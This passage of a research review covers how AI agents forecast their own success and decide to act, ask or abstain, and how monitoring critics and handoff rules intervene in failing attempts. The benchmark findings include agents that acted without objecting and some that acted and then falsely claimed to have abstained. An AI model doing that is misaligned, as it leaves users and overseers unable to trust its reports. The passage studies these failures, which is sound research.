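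The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, but their AUROC rose only slightly. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Several smaller models became worse at ranking the contracts. Every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

The models that failed to adjust did so even though the prompt warned that some contracts were very hard and that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. But they had to reply without reasoning first, which may have made it harder to use their record. They also learned the outcomes only of contracts they accepted, so a model that had become too cautious would have had little evidence of its mistake. Better self-prediction would also help agents with harmful aims, because they too gain by avoiding attempts that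 would fail.

### Choices that fit the forecasts

Poor profits could mean that the forecasts were wrong or that the models didn't act on them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model accepted contracts when its forecast was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. A sensible contractor's caution might change with its profit, so they grouped the decisions by the model's profit at the time, from −$8 to $8, and found the threshold that best matched the decisions in each group. These thresholds matched nearly all of every model's decisions. The models were therefore acting on their forecasts, and lost money because the forecasts were too high.

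The thresholds also reveal how cautious a model is. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

q × u(w + 1) + (1 − q) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where q is the threshold, w is the profit so far and u(w) is the value the model places on that profit. With a threshold of 50%, the next dollar is worth as much as the last one. With a threshold of 70%, it is worth only 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%, as much. All the models were cautious in this sense at every level of profit, though most were less so after losing more than $2.

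Caution can make up for overconfidence. A model whose forecasts are all 20 points too high will make the right choices at these stakes if it accepts only contracts it gives more than a 70% chance of success. Caution also explains how Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate could fall so far when its forecasts fell only a little, since a small drop is enough to bring many forecasts below a high threshold.

The match between choices and forecasts is sometimes weaker evidence than it looks. If a model accepts almost every contract, a threshold of zero will match almost all its decisions, whatever its forecasts are. The models also wrote each forecast just before the decision, on the same line, so the forecast may have influenced the decision only because the prompt asked for it first. Success always paid one dollar and failure always cost one dollar, so the experiment could not show whether a model demands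 better odds when failure costs more.

### When the price of help changes

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, did vary the stakes. They gave seven open-weight models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each one, the model could answer alone or consult an expert whose accuracy the prompt stated. A right answer earned one point whoever supplied it, and a consultation cost a fixed fee plus a charge for waiting. If the expert is right with probability a, the consultation costs c and the model is right with probability p, then asking pays only if

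a − c > p

If an expert is right 80% of the time and consulting them deducts 0.1 points from the score, the model should expect to gain from consulting them only if its own chance of being right is below 70%.

All seven models asked more often when they were less confident, which agrees with the contract experiment. With no waiting charge, they asked on 38% to 98% of their least confident tenth of questions and on 0% to 52% of their most confident tenth.

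However, the models hardly responded to the charge for asking. With a waiting charge of 1.5 points, asking scored −0.5 at best, even when the expert was correct, while a wrong answer without help scored zero. The models still asked between 21% and 94% of the time. They also responded little to the quality of the help. With no charges, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 6.

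Part of the problem was that the models struggled to turn probabilities and costs into a decision. In a version with no questions to answer, they chose the better option in only 59% to 69% of trials when the prompt gave the probabilities and costs. When it also gave the expected score for each option, they chose correctly in 83% to nearly 100% of trials. But in a test of three of the models on real questions, adding the expected scores made their answers less accurate.

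A simple program decided when to ask for help better than the models did. In a separate test of eight models on trivia questions, You et al. applied the expected-score rule to the models' recalibrated forecasts and left the answers unchanged. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. Using each model's average accuracy instead of its forecasts worked just as well, so most of the gain came from correctly comparing the chance of success with the points at stake, rather than from the forecasts for individual questions.

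Stronger models seem to be much better at comparing the expected costs of their options. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tests whether models correctly decide whether to delegate a job to a partner that sometimes fails. In one example, the partner has a 73.5% chance of success, delegating costs 3.18 on average, and the backup option costs 3.5, so the model should delegate. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in 962 of 972 decisions (99%), compared with 91% for GPT-6 Luna, 85% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 81% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These decisions depend on the partner's chance of success rather than the model's own, so a model could do very well on this test and still overestimate its own chance of success.

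Some newer models still made the earlier mistake. In a comparison of 46 models from nine developers, with smaller samples, You and colleagues found that 16 asked on more than half of the questions at the highest waiting charge.

### Reasons not to act

In all of these experiments, the prompt offered the model a choice between doing the work and avoiding it. Users rarely offer that choice explicitly, so an agent has to recognize for itself when it should stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments, tests this ability. Each pair consists of a task the agent should carry out and a version with one difference that makes acting wrong, where the agent should abstain by refusing or asking for clarification.

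In one task, for example, the agent is told to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing on it. In the variant where the agent should abstain, the file's own details give the version as 2024, but the official registry gives it as 2025.

The table groups the eight reasons to abstain and gives the share of pairs on which agents handled both versions correctly, averaged over all models.

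| Kind of problem | Reasons to abstain | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| The tools cannot do the job | a necessary tool is missing; a tool fails | 61% |
| The consequences could be serious | the action has high stakes; a risk emerges during the work | 46% |
| Information is lacking | a detail is missing; the request is ambiguous; the evidence conflicts | 40% |
| The instructions conflict | two requirements contradict each other | 33% |

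To score an agent, a program checked whether it had taken the task's critical action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and GPT-5.4 judged whether its final reply amounted to acting or abstaining. To pass a task where it should abstain, an agent had to both refrain from the action and say so. For tasks that only asked for a report, the score depended on GPT-5.4's judgment alone.

Requiring an agent to respond correctly to both versions of a task prevents it from scoring well with a strategy that ignores the task. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets every pair wrong. An agent that acts with probability x regardless of the task gets a pair right with probability x(1 − x), which is at most 25%.

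The researchers tested 17 models, running each task once. The table shows nine of the models. To separate restraint from general ability, its last column counts only pairs where the model completed the version that called for action.

| Model | Both versions correct | Abstained correctly, among pairs where it could do the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 77.6% |
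| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7% | 61.8% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 40.9% |

The 17 models scored 45.7% on average. Most of the errors came from acting too readily, since the models passed 80.6% of the tasks that required action and 59.1% of those that required abstention. The two best models had the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on tasks that required action (90.5% against 76.5%), and Claude Opus 4.7 did better on tasks that required abstention (79.0% against 65.4%).

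Being able to do a task did not help a model recognize when it should not do it. Within each model, the correlation between passing one version of a pair and passing the other averaged −0.10. Multiplying Gemini 3.1 Pro's two pass rates gives 59%, almost exactly its paired score, as expected if the two abilities were unrelated. Across generations, the Claude and Gemini models became better at abstaining, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at abstaining.

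In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, the agent had already received the tool result that contained it. Other agents acted before checking, including seven models that canceled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Agents stopped no more often on tasks that involved changing something, such as a file or a booking, than on tasks that only asked for information.

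When agents should have abstained, they did so properly in 59.9% of attempts and went ahead without objecting in 19.7%. In another 17.8%, they didn't act but didn't say so, which does no damage but leaves the user unsure whether they acted. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have abstained.

These results are weaker evidence about self-prediction than about judgment in general. Liu and colleagues did not ask agents to forecast success, so an agent that carried on may have expected to succeed or may never have considered the question. Most of the reasons to abstain also concern the request or its consequences. None of the tasks is one that the agent should decline simply because it is too hard, which is what the contract experiment tested. Agents did best when a tool was missing or broken, the reason closest to being unable to do the job. But a missing tool is a definite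 obstacle and probably much easier to notice than a 30% chance of success.

### Judging an action and taking it

An agent might know when it should ask and still not ask while working. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared the judgments and actions of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In the judging test, the model read a user's instruction and a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. In the acting test, the model received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks and carried them out with simulated tools.

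Every model chose to ask permission less often when acting than when judging a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of the drop may be harmless, because the acting test did not show the model the proposed action, and the model might have picked a safer one that needed no permission. Three of the models also took tests in which a written policy stated when to ask, and they made the right decision almost every time, so the models did not simply lack the ability to follow rules.

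This also matters for the contract experiment, where the prompt required a forecast and a decision before every job. An agent that declines sensibly when prompted this way may not make a forecast when a user just gives it a job.

### How often Claude Code asks

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how often Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification in about 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic had Claude rate the complexity of the user's goal, then counted the turns in which Claude Code asked for clarification and those in which the user interrupted it. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

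Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often as complexity increased, but that rate rose more slowly. On the most complex goals, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to values from Anthropic's chart reported in *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software company Cosmic.

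Anthropic suggests that the pattern shows Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments, may ask unnecessary questions, and may be responding to product features such as Plan Mode.

The rate at which an agent asks questions can't show whether it is calibrated without a record of outcomes. Suppose an agent would fail in 30 of 100 turns on complex goals, and it asks a question in 16 of them. About five of its questions would come in turns where it was going to fail if it chose the turns at random, and all 16 would if it predicted its failures perfectly and asked only then. The rate of asking is 16% either way. An agent could also ask more often on complex goals just because they look hard, without knowing which attempts would fail. To measure calibration, researchers would need to know how often Claude Code succeeded in the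 turns where it did not ask, and how often it would have succeeded without help in the turns where it did.

The reasons for the questions also suggest that low confidence was only part of the story. Claude sorted the stops into groups, and the five most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
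| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

An agent that is confident it can finish the job might still need a password or need the user to choose between two good designs.

User interruptions are also a poor measure of failure. About a third provided missing context or corrections, but 17% came because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Interruptions also depend on how closely users supervise the agent. Newer users interrupted in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, even though the experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each action.

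*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent collection of nearly 18,000 coding sessions that developers agreed to publish, most of them with Claude Code. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. In these sessions, users interrupted more often than the agent asked, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. The researchers note that the rate of asking is much lower than Anthropic's. The two groups of users differ, since these developers were early adopters working on public code, and the mix of simple and complex goals may differ as well.

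The logs also contain more direct evidence of whether the agent succeeded. Users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure, roughly 15 times the rate at which the agent asked a question. Not every correction means that the agent failed, because many of these users were particular about how they wanted the work done. Baumann and colleagues also report only overall rates, which don't show whether users pushed back less often when the agent had asked first.

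## When should a forecast of failure lead to a check, a handoff or a stop?

Software that monitors an agent for signs of failure can step in even if the agent doesn't ask for help. It might have someone check the work, warn the agent, stop the attempt, or hand the task off to a human or a stronger model. Researchers call any of these an intervention.

The usual rule of intervening when failure looks likely did badly in several 2026 experiments, even when the predictions of failure were good, because some failing attempts can't be rescued and some interventions spoil attempts that would have succeeded. Systems trained on the results of past interventions did better, though their gains varied a lot between kinds of task.

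### A threshold and a guarantee

The simplest rule is to intervene only when the forecast chance of success is below a threshold. The break-even rule gives a sensible threshold when forecasts are calibrated. Agents' forecasts are usually too high, so someone has to tune the threshold on past attempts, and that doesn't guarantee it will work well on future tasks.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed a rule that does come with a promise. Their system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan a robot's actions. Suppose a person asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. KnowNo then works as follows:

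1. The model writes four possible next actions, A to D, and the system adds E for anything not on the list.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right. The probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The system keeps every option that scores at or above a cutoff.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a human to choose.

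If the cutoff is 0.1 and the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and everything else less than 0.1, both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one to use.

The cutoff comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. Ren and colleagues collected 400 practice scenarios, labeled the right action in each, and ranked the scores the model gave those actions. For a target success rate of 85%, the cutoff is the 341st highest score, because 0.85 × 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. In a new scenario from the same source, the right action's score is equally likely to land at any of the 401 places in the ranking, so it passes the cutoff with a probability of at least 341/401, just over 85%. In their experiments, they used a slightly stricter cutoff so that one practice set could serve for many new scenarios with 99% confidence.

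The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then asks for help more often. On office kitchen tasks, PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5 both met the 85% target for choosing the right action. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the answer options labelled D and E, and it needed help 86% of the time, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L.

The guarantee depends on new scenarios resembling the practice ones, the human always choosing correctly, and the text that the model reads describing the scene accurately. The robot must also be able to carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, the system using PaLM-2L chose the right action 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guaranteed 85% success rate is also an average over scenarios, so the robot could meet it while failing every time on a rare kind of request.

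KnowNo suits requests that a human can resolve by choosing from a short list. Someone supervising a coding agent rarely has such a list, because the uncertainty is about whether a patch works.

### Guarantees for tasks with many steps

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases are independent of each other and come from the same source as the cases used to calibrate it. An agent's steps break this assumption because each action changes what the agent sees next. Lin and colleagues make the same objection to older methods of estimating uncertainty in general.

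Ren and colleagues treated a whole sequence of steps as one case and gave it the lowest score that any of its right actions received. If that score passes the cutoff, all the others do too, so the robot can use the same cutoff at every step. They tested this on a robot arm that sorted toy food, with a target success rate of 75%. The system planned 76% of the 50 trials correctly, compared with 41% for a planner that never asked for help. But the robot asked for human help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials.

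*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) traces excessive asking to poor scores, which force the system to keep too many options. Its robot first lists what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judges how well each action fits each meaning. This made it ask less often. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) handles tasks that take varying numbers of turns by dividing the permitted error among the turns. For example, a 10% allowance could become 2% for each of five turns, so that the chance of at least one error across the five turns is at most 10%. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains the agent's behavior and the threshold together to find the cheapest combination that meets a chosen reliability.

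Another approach is to test thresholds on complete attempts. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) does this for a small model on a local device that can pass single steps to a larger model in the cloud. One threshold determines when the small model stops reasoning, and the other determines how low the token probabilities of its chosen action must be before the larger model takes over the step. Farzaneh and Simeone ran complete attempts at simulated household tasks with 20 pairs of thresholds. They kept only the pairs that passed a statistical test for both a minimum success rate and a maximum of 70% of steps sent to the cloud, then chose the one that needed the least reasoning. If new tasks come from the same source, the chosen pair has at most a 10% chance of breaking either limit, however the steps within an attempt depend on each other.

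Such guarantees need a wide safety margin. With 20 pairs to test, each must pass at the 0.5% level. A pair would have to succeed on about 63% of 150 household attempts to certify the 52% minimum success rate that Farzaneh and Simeone set. If no pair passes, the small model does everything itself, which stays within the cloud limit but may not meet the minimum success rate.

They also found signs that long reasoning interferes with handoffs. The small model grew more confident in its chosen action as it reasoned, even when the action was poor, so the system handed off fewer of the steps that needed help. On the household tasks, stopping the small model's reasoning early raised the success rate and used 64% less reasoning than a version that let it finish.

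### What the chance of failure leaves out

In the question-answering experiments described earlier, a threshold on the model's own chance of being right was enough to decide when to ask the expert, provided the expert was equally accurate on every question. In a task with many steps, however, the helper's chance of success depends on the state the agent leaves behind. For example, the agent may have deleted a file that nobody can recover, or used up nearly all of its steps.

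The choice therefore depends on the value of the intervention. If h is the attempt so far, then

value of intervention i = Qᵢ(h) − Q_continue(h)

where Qᵢ(h) is the expected result after the intervention, including its cost, and Q_continue(h) is the expected result if the agent carries on. A forecast of failure is about the second term only.

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two attempts that both have an 82% risk of failure, only one of which a handoff can rescue. The table uses invented numbers for this example. Success scores 1 point, failure scores −1, stopping scores 0, and a handoff subtracts 0.05 points. The stronger model would succeed 90% of the time if it took over attempt A and 5% of the time if it took over attempt B.

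| Action | Expected result for A | Expected result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Hand off | 0.75 | −0.95 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the handoff | 1.39 | −0.31 |

The best choice is to hand off A and stop B, which earns a total of 0.75. A rule based only on the 82% forecast must treat A and B the same way, and handing off both loses 0.20 while stopping both earns nothing.

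### Replaying attempts to compare actions

An ordinary record of an attempt shows only the result of the action taken. To find out what the other actions would have led to, Zhang and colleagues replayed attempts by two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in the household simulation ALFWorld. They restored each attempt to a chosen point, checked that every step matched the original, and then ran three versions to the end, in which the agent continued, an expert took over, or the attempt stopped.

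They scored each decision rule by its regret, the result of the best action minus the result of the rule's action, averaged over all the points, so a perfect rule would score zero. The rules used a standard statistical predictor that took 26 features of the attempt so far as input, and two thresholds turned its output into an action. The researchers changed only what the predictor learned to predict.

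| What the predictor learned | Regret, main test | Regret, points mostly in mid-attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| The agent's result if it continued | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| The expert's result | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Both results, as separate predictions | 0.069 | 0.095 |

The main test covered 26 runs. Learning about the expert removed most of the regret, and learning more about the agent's own chances of success removed little. The failure predictions were reasonably good, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. But among the points with a predicted risk above 70%, handing off was best for 46% and stopping for 48%, and the two kinds of point were mixed together across the whole range.

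Recalibration can't separate them, because it changes the scores without changing their order. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues applied Platt scaling to a confidence score, which cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006. After they chose new thresholds to match, the regret stayed at 0.318. (They pooled the runs in this test, so the regret isn't comparable with the table.) Recalibration turned agent C's loss into a profit in the earlier example of ten tasks because agent C applied a fixed break-even point to forecasts that were too high. If someone has already tuned the thresholds on real outcomes, recalibration doesn't improve the decisions.

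The expert in these replays almost certainly made handoffs look better than they would be in real use, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model. After every step, the system chose whether to continue, hand off or stop.

| Rule | Tasks handed off | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand off when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Choose using past results of each action | 35% | 45% |
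| Always hand off | 100% | 40% |

The system that had learned from past results handed off fewer tasks and completed more. The scoring gave 1 point for a success and subtracted 1 for a failure, plus a little for each step and handoff. The system beat the failure-based rule by 0.166 points per task, but it beat stopping every task immediately by only 0.030. This means the failure-based rule did worse than stopping every task immediately, at least under this harsh scoring. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much from stopping hopeless attempts sooner.

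Learning from past results cut regret by 0.396 on ALFWorld, but by only 0.076 on the science simulation ScienceWorld, 0.029 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and 0.019 on HotpotQA, where the margin of error included zero. On GSM8K and HotpotQA, the intervention had the same model check its work and answer again, which may have been too weak for any rule to use well. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with one that always supplied the right answer, the gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K but hardly changed on HotpotQA. The larger gain on GSM8K is a little awkward to interpret. If help always succeeds, a rule needs only a perfect forecast of failure, so the gain must come from better estimates and not from information that a failure forecast inherently lacks.

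Collecting the training data roughly doubled the computation needed to run the agent from each chosen point. In a related test, a quarter of the extra runs preserved 92% of the gain. The method also needs an environment that researchers can reset, such as a simulation, because some actions in a live system, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone.

### Warnings that do harm

Stopping an attempt or handing it off takes the task away from the agent. A milder option is to warn the agent and let it carry on, but this can do a lot of damage. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, called a critic, to predict failure from an agent's steps. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action so the agent could retry, or left the action in place and added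 a warning.

The researchers tested both interventions with and without recalibrating the critic. The table shows the share of tasks completed without a critic and with the best of the four variants.

| Tasks | Agent | No critic | Best variant with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
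| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotpotQA even with the best variant. The AUROC may overstate the critic's skill, because the 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks, so a critic could score highly by recognizing which tasks were hard. But the interventions also fell short for reasons that a better critic would not fix.

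Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three rates. Let p be the agent's failure rate without interventions. Let r be the recovery rate, the share of those failures that become successes with interventions, and let d be the disruption rate, the share of successes that become failures. Interventions then add p × r to the success rate and take away (1 − p) × d:

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

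This is above zero when pr > d − pd. Moving pd to the left gives p(r + d) > d, so interventions help only if

p > d / (r + d)

In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, intervening rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (the recovery rate) and spoiled about 56% of those that would have succeeded (the disruption rate). At these rates, intervening raises the success rate only if the agent fails more than 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of its tasks. The agent failed 89%, so the expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. With an equally accurate critic and the same two rates, an agent that failed only 40% of its tasks would lose 0.60 × 0.56 − 0.40 × 0.12, or about 29 points.

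Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of this kind, with 50 to 100 tasks, before anyone switches interventions on. The formula is certain to fit the trial it came from, so it needs to be tested on later results. Here it correctly predicted a gain, but a smaller one than in the trial. Undoing the last action gained 4.7 points in the trial, and the best variant gained 2.8 points on all 202 tasks. The disruption rate is also estimated from very few cases, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time completes only five or six tasks out of 50.

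Chance also inflates both rates. Because results vary from run to run, a second run with no intervention would still show some "recoveries" and some "disruptions". On average the two would cancel out, and the threshold d/(r + d) would equal the failure rate. Some of the 56% disruption rate in ALFWorld is therefore probably due to chance, and repeated runs without the critic would show how much.

Luck can't explain the loss of 26 points, though. Nearly all of the harm came from interventions in an agent's first two steps, when it was about to succeed. Undoing a single action often led the agent to drop a correct answer and try something else, such as a needless search, which set off further interventions. On HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B completed 57% of the tasks when left alone, 54% with the critic at its best threshold, and 53% with a rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step.

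Even if a perfect critic undid actions only in attempts that would otherwise fail, the three agents' success rates on HotpotQA would rise by only 4 to 8 points, which means recovering 11% to 18% of their failures. Running each task twice and having a perfect judge choose the better attempt would add 7 to 11 points. Real judges are far from perfect, as the terminal experiments by Suvarna and colleagues showed, but judging finished attempts can't disrupt them.

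### How many rounds of checking and repair?

Checking an agent's work often leads to a repair, then another check and perhaps another repair. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when this loop goes on too long. In the main stress test, Qwen2.5-3B answered 500 GSM8K problems, then checked and repaired its own answers. The researchers altered numbers or conditions in the repairer's copy of the problem, while the checker saw the original.

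Before any repair, 70.0% of the answers were right. That fell to 24.6% after one forced repair of every answer and to 11.6% after five. In a test without altered problems, five repairs raised the share of right answers from 74.0% to 87.5%.

Two rates explain the difference. Let α be the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer and β the chance that it breaks a right one. If an answer is right with probability b, another repair changes that probability by

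(1 − b)α − bβ

which is above zero only if b < α / (α + β). This is the condition from the warnings experiment again, with α as the recovery rate, β as the disruption rate and 1 − b as the failure rate.

| Test | α | β | Repair only if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.423 | 0.020 | 95% |
| Stress | 0.320 | 0.786 | 29% |

Confidence of 70% in an answer is a reason to repair it in the first test but to leave it alone in the second. Using a fixed number of repairs or the same confidence threshold in both tests will therefore be wrong in one of them.

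If α and β stayed constant, repeated repairs would move the share of correct answers towards α / (α + β), which is 29% in the stress test. The actual share fell to 11.6%, so later repairs must have done more harm than the first. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes stable rates only over short stretches.

The checker judged each answer eight times to estimate b. In the stress test, it accepted 82% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an answer with five votes out of eight has about a 75% chance of being right, and one with four votes has about a 27% chance. The stopping rule therefore keeps an answer with five votes and repairs one with four. In one example, the model's correct answer of $75 received four votes. The repairer read "every 17 minutes" where the original problem had "every 10 minutes" and changed the answer to $40, which then received six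 votes. At these rates, the stopping rule would also have sent the $75 answer for repair.

Over all 500 problems, the rule produced 72.2% correct answers with an average of 0.72 repairs per problem. That is 61 percentage points better than forcing five repairs, but its 2.2-point lead over making no repairs could be due to chance. In this test, the rule was useful mainly because it prevented harmful repairs.

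The rule can also fail badly. With Llama-3-8B, the share of right answers fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. The checker accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, and the estimates of its error rates were far off. For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a cruder rule that needs no estimates and replaces an answer only if the new one gets at least five more votes out of eight. This rule kept Llama's share of right answers at 79.3%, but in the ordinary test it reached only 81.0%, compared with 87.5% for five forced repairs.

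Repeated repair can do harm even with a good checker. On a set of harder mathematics problems, five forced repairs cut the share of right answers from 80% to 15%, although the checker accepted 88% of right answers and only 11% of wrong ones. Repeated repair did harm in six of the eight settings that Wu and colleagues studied. At least four of those six used altered problems, so the count is weak evidence of how often repair does harm in ordinary use.

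### Choosing the moment to step in

The effect of an intervention may depend on the step at which it happens. To test this, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tried four kinds of intervention at every step of 1,864 attempts and let the agent finish each time, producing about 82,000 alternative endings. The agents were Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, and the tasks came from AppWorld, ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop.

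The interventions were:

- asking the agent to reflect on its goal;
- having a critic check the work and suggest a correction;
- having a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, choose the next action;
- giving the agent advice based on a list of common failures.

Li and colleagues then tested which of 14 uncertainty measures, all calculated from the model's token probabilities, could have identified the right moment.

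On AppWorld, the measures combined identified failing attempts with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the measures that best identified failing attempts were no better than the others at finding the step where help would work, and for Qwen they tended to be worse. P(True), the probability that a model assigns to its own output being correct, was among the weakest at identifying failing attempts but the most consistent at finding that step. Its typical rank correlation with the benefit of advice at each step was still only 0.15.

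The best time to intervene may be before the agent's first error. In the AppWorld attempts that an intervention could rescue, intervening helped most around the middle, while the first error usually came in the last third. Intervening at a step that a judge had marked as wrong helped less than intervening at one marked as correct.

Li and colleagues trained a system on the alternative endings to estimate the benefit of advice at each step. They also limited how many successful attempts it could disturb, because intervening in those cannot raise the score. On AppWorld, intervening at a random point of a successful attempt lowered the score by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen, depending on the type of intervention. Some of this loss is due to chance, as with the warnings above, because rerunning part of a successful attempt can only match its score or lower it.

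The trained system improved on the unaided agent in all 12 combinations of task set, agent and timing (during the attempt, or afterwards by going back to an earlier step), by 7.8 points on average. It beat the best of five existing uncertainty-based triggers in 11 of the 12, by 2.9 points on average. As in the ALFWorld replays, the result depended on what the system was trained on. On AppWorld, Gemma completed 69.0% of the tasks unaided. When it went back to an earlier step after the attempt, it completed 69.3% if the system choosing the step was trained to predict failure, and 73.4% if that system was trained on the measured benefits. During the attempt, the two systems were much closer, at 72.5% and 73.6%.

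Advice based on common failures worked better than the other three interventions, one of which let the stronger model choose a single action. This doesn't show that advice would also work better than handing the stronger model the rest of the task.

The agent's stated confidence was of little use as a trigger. Gemma reported 100% confidence on 86% of its steps, so the number could hardly distinguish one step from another. On AppWorld, a system that used only this number gained at most about a third as much as one that used all 14 measures. But the full set requires token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.
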